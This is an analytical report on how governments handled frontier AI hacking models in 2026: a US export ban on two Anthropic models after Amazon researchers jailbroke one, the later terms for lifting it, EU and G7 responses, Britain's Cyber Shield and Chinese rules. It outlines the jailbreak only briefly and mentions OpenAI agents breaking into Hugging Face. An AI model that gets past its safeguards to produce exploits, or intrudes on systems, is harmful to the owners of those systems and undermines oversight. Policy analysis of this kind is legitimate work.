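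The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that the president could not have gone further anyway, because existing security laws gave the government no obvious way to compel a company to submit a model. But the clause did not affect the government's other powers over models already on sale.

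### When the 30 days start

The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before developers "release such models to other trusted partners", which can come much earlier than public release. Many reports instead describe the access as coming before public release, including an Associated Press story printed in Newsday (2026).

Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 August. Under the order, the government could have it from 2 May. If the period were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get it on 2 July, a month after the partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and never planned a general release, so counting back from a public release would have left the government with no date for early access to the model that had alarmed it most.

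The limit of 30 days is also a maximum. A developer could offer a week, or nothing at all, without breaking the order.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It offered Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most requests about hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing members for defensive work. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

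The testers were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of behaviours rather than just one.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. These controls can apply inside the country because American law may treat giving a foreigner access to restricted technology as an export.

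Anthropic turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking its own account holders would not have been enough, because many businesses had built Claude into their products, and a foreign employee could be using an American company's software.

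The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told Anthropic orally that they knew of a jailbreak. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

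In its first statement, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The omission was significant, although Anthropic maintained that the work was routine for defenders.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the ban. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the White House was reportedly also reacting to unauthorised access to restricted models. The government was also on poor terms with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's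 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). These disputes do not show that the ban was a punishment, but the government's letter gave no reasons, so the suspicion remained.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

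Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things to which Anthropic had agreed:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

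Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. The company also publicly committed to give officials earlier access to models that advance hacking or other security-related abilities, along with their safeguards, and to contribute staff and computing power. It said it would join the new vulnerability clearinghouse. Anthropic had been discussing such cooperation for ten weeks, so the ban did not prompt all of these commitments, but the company now made them knowing that the government could stop its sales.

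Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government had judged the old safeguards too risky on 12 June, but according to Anthropic, the government's own researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

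Although the formal export controls had ended, on 1 July Mythos 5 was available again only to American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the foreign and remaining American members of Project Glasswing.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it announced that it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further work with the government.

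OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but officials had just shut down a competitor's product overnight. The administration had promised not to create a licensing system, yet by the end of June two leading developers were waiting for its approval to expand access to their newest models. Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a hacking-related model announced on 21 July, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

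### Security against access for defenders

The security case for the ban rests on the risk that a more serious jailbreak would follow the first. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 differed from it only in having safeguards. If someone had found a universal jailbreak, anyone with a Fable account could have gained much of that ability. Withdrawing the model later would not have undone any attacks. The administration said it feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. A temporary ban gave officials time to find out whether Amazon's discovery was an isolated weakness.

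The published evidence about that discovery is much weaker than this general argument. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that all of them produced the same exploit demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so an American export ban could hardly keep this capability from China. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the Commerce Department's letter contained no evidence against the results.

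Nationality was also a poor predictor of who would misuse the model. If Anthropic had been able to apply the directive exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at an American hospital would have lost access. A measure aimed at misuse would more naturally check how people used the model, or verify who they were before giving them its most dangerous abilities.

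Ferren objected mainly that the ban took tools away from defenders when they most needed them. He cited estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind the American ones, and argued that the United States should use this period to find and patch as many flaws as possible. The 18 days of export controls took up between 7% and 20% of that time. He also thought sudden restrictions would discourage allies from relying on American AI. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly made a similar point to other G7 leaders.

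The practical loss to defenders was probably smaller than Ferren's argument suggests. Fable 5 already refused most security work, so the more serious loss was Mythos 5, which few organisations had. Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, because the directive did not cover it. They were also finding flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, so 18 more days with Mythos 5 might mainly have added to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. An organisation that repairs its own code would have lost more, since it could have started repairing each flaw at once.

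A short pause for experts to examine a new jailbreak would have been easier to defend if the government had explained it and applied the same standard to other companies. Anthropic's warning that this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" is plausible, because no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to discover. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two measures. The proposal would also suit Anthropic, because a shared scale would make it harder for officials to treat a minor failure as an emergency.

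### What the agencies delivered

The agencies produced something for each of the order's main projects, but they made little of it public.

| Project | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | 2 July | Announced as Gold Eagle on 14 July |
| Classified test and threshold | 1 August | Secret |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Finished on time, according to the White House, but still unpublished on 10 September |
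| Trusted partners | No separate deadline | Unclear in August who would qualify |

#### The clearinghouse

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive vulnerabilities and rank them by urgency. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with industry partners, using existing powers and money. The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but did not say how many flaws had been received or repaired. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* pointed out that the announcement did not name the open-source groups and infrastructure companies involved. The launch came 12 days after the deadline set by the order, in a clause identified in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

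A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that specialists considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. This would help a hospital facing hundreds of updates at once. It would do less for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because it wouldn't give them more time to write patches.

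Companies also had legal reasons to be cautious. Ropes & Gray warned that a court might later order a participant to hand over the vulnerability data it had shared. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information protects some exchanges from liability, but participants would have to check that theirs qualified.

#### The framework

On 3 August the White House said the testing framework was complete but would not release it. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

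The next day, White House staff went through it with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement. This report is the best public evidence of who takes part, though it does not show which models any of them have since submitted.

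People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose a risk to national security and are closed, meaning that their developers do not publish the weights. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review each model, with no single office in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and employees have limited access.

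Officials wanted to review models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, because an early version can behave differently from the finished one. But a review that begins shortly before release cannot catch problems that arise earlier, while a company is testing the model or using it internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were partly running on an unreleased model. If the limits on employees apply to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks they might, they would reduce this danger for no more than 30 days.

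The framework also excludes open models, though the order does not. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. A practical argument for it is that Chinese developers would be unlikely to give their models to the NSA. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration was discussing restrictions on Chinese models separately. The Commerce Department had considered a trade blacklist that would in effect bar Americans from using some of them without a licence.

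The exclusion spares American open-model developers a review, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not rely on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as quoted by Forlini. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

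There are good reasons to keep the hacking test secret, but they do not apply to the rules on confidentiality, the length of reviews or the choice of trusted partners. Smaller developers need those rules to plan a release, and hospitals and foreign governments need them to find out whether they can get early access.

Responsibility inside the White House was also unclear. Congress had created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate this kind of work, but Lawfare doubted that the office was leading the response to Mythos. In late November the White House said it was reorganising its cyber policy staff after leadership changes, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

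### The bills in Congress

Only Congress clearly had the authority to require testing and set the conditions for blocking a release. In early June, a bipartisan group circulated a draft national AI framework that would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A narrower draft from the House Science Committee that month would have given CAISI a basis in law.

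The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which had been introduced by August, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. Congress and the public could examine a civilian agency's decisions more easily, but the agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of how foreign hackers operate.

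On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, which could make it easier for developers to choose lenient ones. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

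After the June ban, Anthropic had called for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its bill would have made that ban very difficult to impose, since a jailbreak that eight other models could match is poor evidence of imminent catastrophe. But the same standard could also prevent officials from acting in time against a real danger. A court would ask them to predict when a model will cause serious harm, and the British tests had shown how hard that is to do from laboratory results.

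In mid-October Congress was still considering these proposals. Developers could decline to submit a model for testing, but the Commerce Department could use export controls against a model it considered dangerous.

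## Allies seek access and build their own defences, June to October 2026

The American export ban of 12 June 2026 applied to all foreigners, including people in countries that share intelligence with the United States. Allied governments had spent the spring trying to get the strongest models for cyber defence, and now they also had to plan for losing access to them.

### Defending a country with someone else's model

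A government that relies on a foreign model can lose access if the developer restricts it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, or if the developer's own government orders a restriction, as the US government did in June. A customer can negotiate notice periods and prices with the developer, but a contract cannot exempt the developer from its own government's orders.

The harm from losing access to a model depends on how people use it. A hospital that has used the model once to search its software for flaws keeps the list, but one whose AI agent constantly monitors its network loses that protection when the model stops working. The National Academies expect defenders to gain most from continuous use, so the countries that adopt it most widely would have the most to lose. An open model is safer in this respect because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later decides.

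Access was uneven even before the ban. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by 3 June, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, and OpenAI had agreed to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own restricted model. Most other governments had no such arrangement.

Close ties to Washington did not win Britain an exemption in June. Downing Street asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The same article lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access. ENISA may not have had access to lose, because The Next Web also reports that Anthropic was still negotiating the agency's access a few days earlier. Foreign members of Project Glasswing still had the older Mythos Preview.

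### Canada, France and the Commission respond

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters on his way to the G7 summit that the ban showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier in June, his government had announced a plan to help "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The Canadian developer Cohere had bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha that year. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wanted partnerships across the G7 that would let each country own its models, data and computing power, an arrangement that Cohere sells.

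French political leaders urged the government to speed up its support for Mistral. President Macron had long argued for less dependence on American technology, and his government had begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service. But he also wanted more access to American models, and as host of the summit he could put that on the agenda.

The European Commission's first response was cautious. Two days after the ban, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was assessing the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. He accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not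 a security risk (Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The Commission therefore objected to Europe's exclusion but did not dispute that a government might need to restrict access.

### The G7 summit at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening, representatives of several members raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The scheme would let selected allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models to build cyber defences, even if other foreigners could not. The phrase "trusted partners" came from Trump's executive order of 2 June.

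On the last day, the leaders had lunch with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of smaller companies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads the guest list as a sign that none of the other members wanted to depend on the United States.

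It was only the second time G7 leaders had met business figures in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, expected the session to matter because the executives could tell Trump that America's security depended on help from its partners. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made a similar argument at the lunch. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, quoted in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly.

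Two passages in the leaders' agreed text are relevant to hacking. In the first, the leaders supported sharing data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. If they carried this out, Canada could rely on a British test without repeating it, although the network of testing institutes was already working on common methods. In the second, they asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The expert group advises finance ministers and central banks, so it is better placed to help banks than hospitals.

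Neither passage gave anyone access to a model. Kirton puts G7 members' compliance at 74% for their earlier AI commitments and 91% for their 2025 digital commitments. Those rates are encouraging, although a government can keep a promise of more dialogue by holding a meeting.

The trusted partners proposal did not get beyond discussion at the summit. Macron said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks. But when Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, every approved user was American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. On 1 July, Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners.

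That day, Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its own talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing, and that it was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Two weeks after Evian, the allies had more meetings planned but no scheme they could apply to. The testing framework that American officials completed in August still did not make clear who counted as a trusted partner.

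### The EU action plan of 7 July

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that Europe could remain a user of AI systems "that others can suddenly switch off". The plan sets out work for the Commission, ENISA and the member states, and places no new legal duties on companies.

The binding rules come from earlier laws. The AI Act covers developers of frontier models. The NIS2 Directive requires operators in 18 critical sectors, from energy to waste management, to manage their security risks. The Cyber Resilience Act will require software and hardware manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until 11 December 2027. In the plan, the Commission also urges member states to finish writing NIS2 into national law, which was due by October 2024.

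#### Testing and access

Most organisations that examine frontier models before release are outside the EU, so the Commission wants to fund a European one, whose tests must include cybersecurity. Developers could use it for the outside evaluations expected under the Code of Practice, and its results would help the Commission's AI Office judge developers' safeguards. The new evaluator is due to open in 2027. If hacking ability kept growing at the rate Britain's institute estimated in February, models would by then be completing tasks about two to 14 times as long as in July 2026, depending on the month it opened.

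The plan responds to the June ban with a "European Blueprint for structured access", a guidance document that will set criteria for which European authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers should get a restricted model, and what protections they need to keep others from gaining access. It will also cover what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission may explore buying access jointly with member states.

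The blueprint could help a developer that wants to admit European users but cannot easily tell which ones to trust. It cannot make an unwilling developer cooperate, and it does not bind the US government.

ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure testing platform. A water company, for example, could learn how an AI agent behaves on a simulated copy of its control systems without endangering the real supply. Participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so the platform is of little use for testing a model they cannot get.

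#### Repairing software

Project Glasswing had shown that finding flaws was now much easier than fixing them. The European Commission describes the same imbalance and thinks it favours attackers. ENISA is to prepare the EU's vulnerability database for more reports, and operators are to get clearer guidance on which flaws to fix first. The EU has also reserved emergency help from private security companies. The plan encourages member states to use some of this help before an attack, for example to scan their systems for weaknesses.

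ENISA will run a Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign to identify the open-source components on which essential services most depend, then match their maintainers with sponsors willing to lend skilled staff or AI tools. The sponsors might be governments, infrastructure operators or manufacturers. To support the campaign, the Commission cites the security company Black Duck, which found high- or critical-risk flaws in 80% to 89% of codebases in sectors such as energy, health care and transport. Black Duck sells products that find such flaws, but the problem is real.

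This meets the maintainers' needs better than another way to send them reports. They were already far behind on the flaws Anthropic had sent them, and most of them lacked time. But sponsorship is voluntary, and the plan sets no target for the number of projects or sponsors.

#### Investment

The third pillar is money for European technology. The EU is spending €200 million from its research and digital programmes on AI for cybersecurity and on securing AI itself. It will also hold a contest, similar to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that help security teams repair vulnerabilities. Other measures would open public computing centres to defenders and train security staff to use AI.

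The European Commission estimates that building Europe's own frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. That is roughly a thousand or more times the research money, so the plan can pay for better defensive tools but not for a European replacement for Mythos.

#### The deadlines

| Measure | Led by | Date in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to evaluate AI models | Commission | 2027 |
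| Blueprint for structured access | Commission and ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Commission's research centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Advice on AI-powered threats | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better vulnerability management | Commission, ENISA, member states and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Open-source campaign, first pilot | ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
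| Contest for repair systems | Commission | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Access to public computing | Commission and member states | None |
| Training for security staff | Commission, member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 |

Five of the nine measures were due by 31 December 2026, so none of those five was overdue in early December. The two that began in the third quarter have no finishing date, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for completing them.

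### The Commission's powers over frontier models

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with powers that range from demanding information to ordering a developer to withdraw a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it has used these powers, because it can ask a developer for documents without announcing it.

The Commission can use these powers to keep a dangerous model away from Europeans, but not to obtain a useful one for European hospitals and banks, so they do not solve the problem that the June ban created. They also apply to models that developers offer in the EU, so they have little bearing on a model that the US government has reserved for Americans.

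Enforcement may make access harder to negotiate. The Commission supervises the same companies whose models it wants for defence, and the Trump administration objects to foreign rules on American technology. Regnier told Axios that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in the planned dialogue, but it may not be clear whether Washington accepts that until the Commission imposes its first large fine.

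### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. They planned to begin with competitiveness and sovereignty and then turn to safety, security and international cooperation, according to *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026). Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI's dangers, joined the leaders. A note prepared for the meeting listed what Europe was buying from outside suppliers: computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models (*EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin*, EconoTimes, 2026).

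Afterwards, von der Leyen said the EU was planning seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, with about €30 billion of investment. She estimated that Europe's wider technological independence would need at least €500 billion and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That morning, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactories had stalled over a dispute about the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

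The leaders did not settle who would pay. Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*, contrast this with the meeting's firm result on Ukraine, a European team for the peace talks. The leaders also discussed cybersecurity, but their AI announcements were mostly about investment and further meetings. They will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

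### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain responded with plans to automate more of its own defence. Security Minister Dan Jarvis proposed a "national cyber shield" in his April speech asking AI companies for help. He argued that "off-the-shelf vendor solutions" would not be enough to protect essential services, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The NCSC published an outline of the shield on 7 July, the same day as the EU's plan.

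In the outline, "red" AI agents look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems while "blue" agents defend them in real time. Each organisation would control the agents on its own network, and the agents would exchange warnings, so that an attack on one electricity company could alert the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six things the system needs:

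- AI that is reliable enough for live networks and can explain its actions.
- Agents that answer to separate organisations but can communicate securely.
- Agents that find and deal with vulnerabilities on a scale people cannot match.
- Agents that use shared information to detect and contain intruders.
- Automatic scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed flaws.
- Automatic countermeasures across the country, such as blocking known malicious websites.

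The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC expects some functions to need significant research. It plans to start with defenders in government and critical sectors, then expand what works, but gave no dates.

In October, HM Treasury allotted £60 million to Cyber Shield, including £25 million for a fund open to British AI and security companies (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Another £70 million will pay for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre to search critical infrastructure and the wider economy for flaws, and the AI Security Institute will get an extra £120 million. Stan (2026) notes in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury did not specify when the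 tools would be in use or how far they could act without a person's approval.

The second omission matters more. In the study of DARPA's contest, reviewers rejected more than a third of the patches that AI coding agents wrote. An agent with a similar error rate and permission to change live systems could interrupt the services it is meant to protect. If a person has to approve each repair, the shield will be safer but can work only as fast as that person.

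Finding more flaws will also not help much by itself, because somebody then has to repair them. Stan reports that in October a British minister said AI had found 500 new flaws in some public bodies. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, likewise thinks success will depend on execution as well as technology. The NCSC pointed out that many organisations do not follow the good practice it already recommends.

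The UK government has mostly tried to persuade companies to improve their security. In July 2026, about 60 companies, including Marks & Spencer and Microsoft UK, backed a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. They promised to treat security as a board-level concern, join the NCSC's warning service and follow its basic standards. A bill introduced in November 2025 would make patching and incident reporting compulsory in energy, transport, health and water, but it had not become law when the pledge appeared, according to Asokan (2026), in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*.

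The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability, but it wants to deliver the system with leading AI developers, most of which are American. Britain could own the agents and the network and still be unable to keep them running if the model they depend on became unavailable. The NCSC could reduce that risk by designing the agents to switch between models, including open ones that run on British computers.

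### National capacity or pooled access

European researchers agreed that the ban was a warning but disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI. Others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

Supporters of building at home argue that only a model running on a country's own computers is safe from a foreign government's orders. But European developers are behind, and they lack large data centres and the power stations to run them. The plans discussed in Dublin would take years even if they were funded. Chatham House doubts that the next model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos will come from outside the United States or China.

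It recommends that middle powers coordinate instead of each seeking its own deal with a superpower. They could bargain as a bloc, share warnings through the network of testing institutes, and set up private crisis channels in a country such as Switzerland, Singapore or Britain. Part of this cooperation already existed, since Japan and Singapore had led joint tests with Britain. The approach is attractive because a group of countries can start sharing test results long before any of them could build a frontier model.

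The weakness of pooled access is that the supplier's government still makes the final decision. Chatham House made its case nine days before the ban and warned that closeness to a superpower would not guarantee access in a crisis. Britain's failure to get an exemption supports that warning. It also counts against coordination, because there is no evidence that several allies asking together would have done better that weekend.

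Allies can offer Washington a market for American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the ban undermined the administration's own policy of selling American AI abroad. But allies can only credibly threaten to buy elsewhere if they have alternatives, so some investment in European, Canadian or open models would strengthen their bargaining position even if those models stayed behind the American ones.

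Testing and repair are the cheapest places to start, because trained staff remain useful whichever model they have. The European Commission already advises organisations to begin with the open models available now. If a hospital had practised switching to one of these, a ban like the one in June would still weaken its defence, but its staff would not have to learn how to switch during the emergency.

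## China's rules and its talks with the United States, 2023 to 2026

Chinese developers publish many of the open models that such a hospital could switch to. Chinese law closely controls what content these models may produce for the public and which officials hear first about a software flaw, but the rules in force at the start of 2026 set no limit on a model's hacking ability.

### The rules at home

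China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to support research and computing power, strengthen risk monitoring, and use AI to improve cyber defence. The article states policy and creates no test or threshold. The amended law also now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators whose failings cause especially serious harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Since November 2025, separate measures have required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant incidents within an hour.

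Under rules from 2021, the maker of a network product must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not a patch exists. Researchers generally may not publish details before the patch, and may not give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used around the world. An Alibaba Cloud employee had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software.

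Early reports help officials warn hospitals and banks. They also give the state a list of unpatched flaws, and Microsoft warned in 2022 that parts of the Chinese government might stockpile them for attacks. The EU has required manufacturers to report flaws since September 2026, but only those attackers are already exploiting, which are worth much less to a spy agency. If Chinese companies search their products with a model like Mythos Preview, the ministry could receive thousands of unpatched flaws. A Chinese version of Project Glasswing would also struggle to include foreign partners, because members could not freely share what they found.

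A Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework lists the use of AI in cyber attacks and the loss of human control among the dangers. It recommends precautions to developers, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

Under measures from August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with China's internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Most of the checks concern banned political content, discrimination and privacy.

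In China, research bodies do most of the known testing of AI models for hacking ability. In July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the models it examined had crossed even the lower of its two warning lines for cyber attacks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in early 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign testing institutes, links existing laboratories and universities.

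### The forums China prefers

China attended the first AI summit despite the dispute over its invitation, and has since agreed to three of the four main declarations.

| Summit | What China agreed to | What it did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | The declaration on frontier risks | The smaller group's statement on testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | No government text | The ministers' promise of shared risk thresholds |
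| Paris, 2025 | The statement on inclusive AI | None of the main texts |
| New Delhi, 2026 | The declaration | None of the main texts |

China signed summit statements that had many signatories and required little of them, but it was absent when smaller groups discussed tests or limits. It is unclear how far this was China's choice. The organisers at Bletchley Park did not include it in the testing group, so only its absence from the ministers' statement in Seoul looks like a refusal.

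China puts more effort into the UN, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and where many developing countries share its interest in access to technology. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal stressed development and shared access. The organisation would give China a permanent institution at home, which no host of the AI summits has had.

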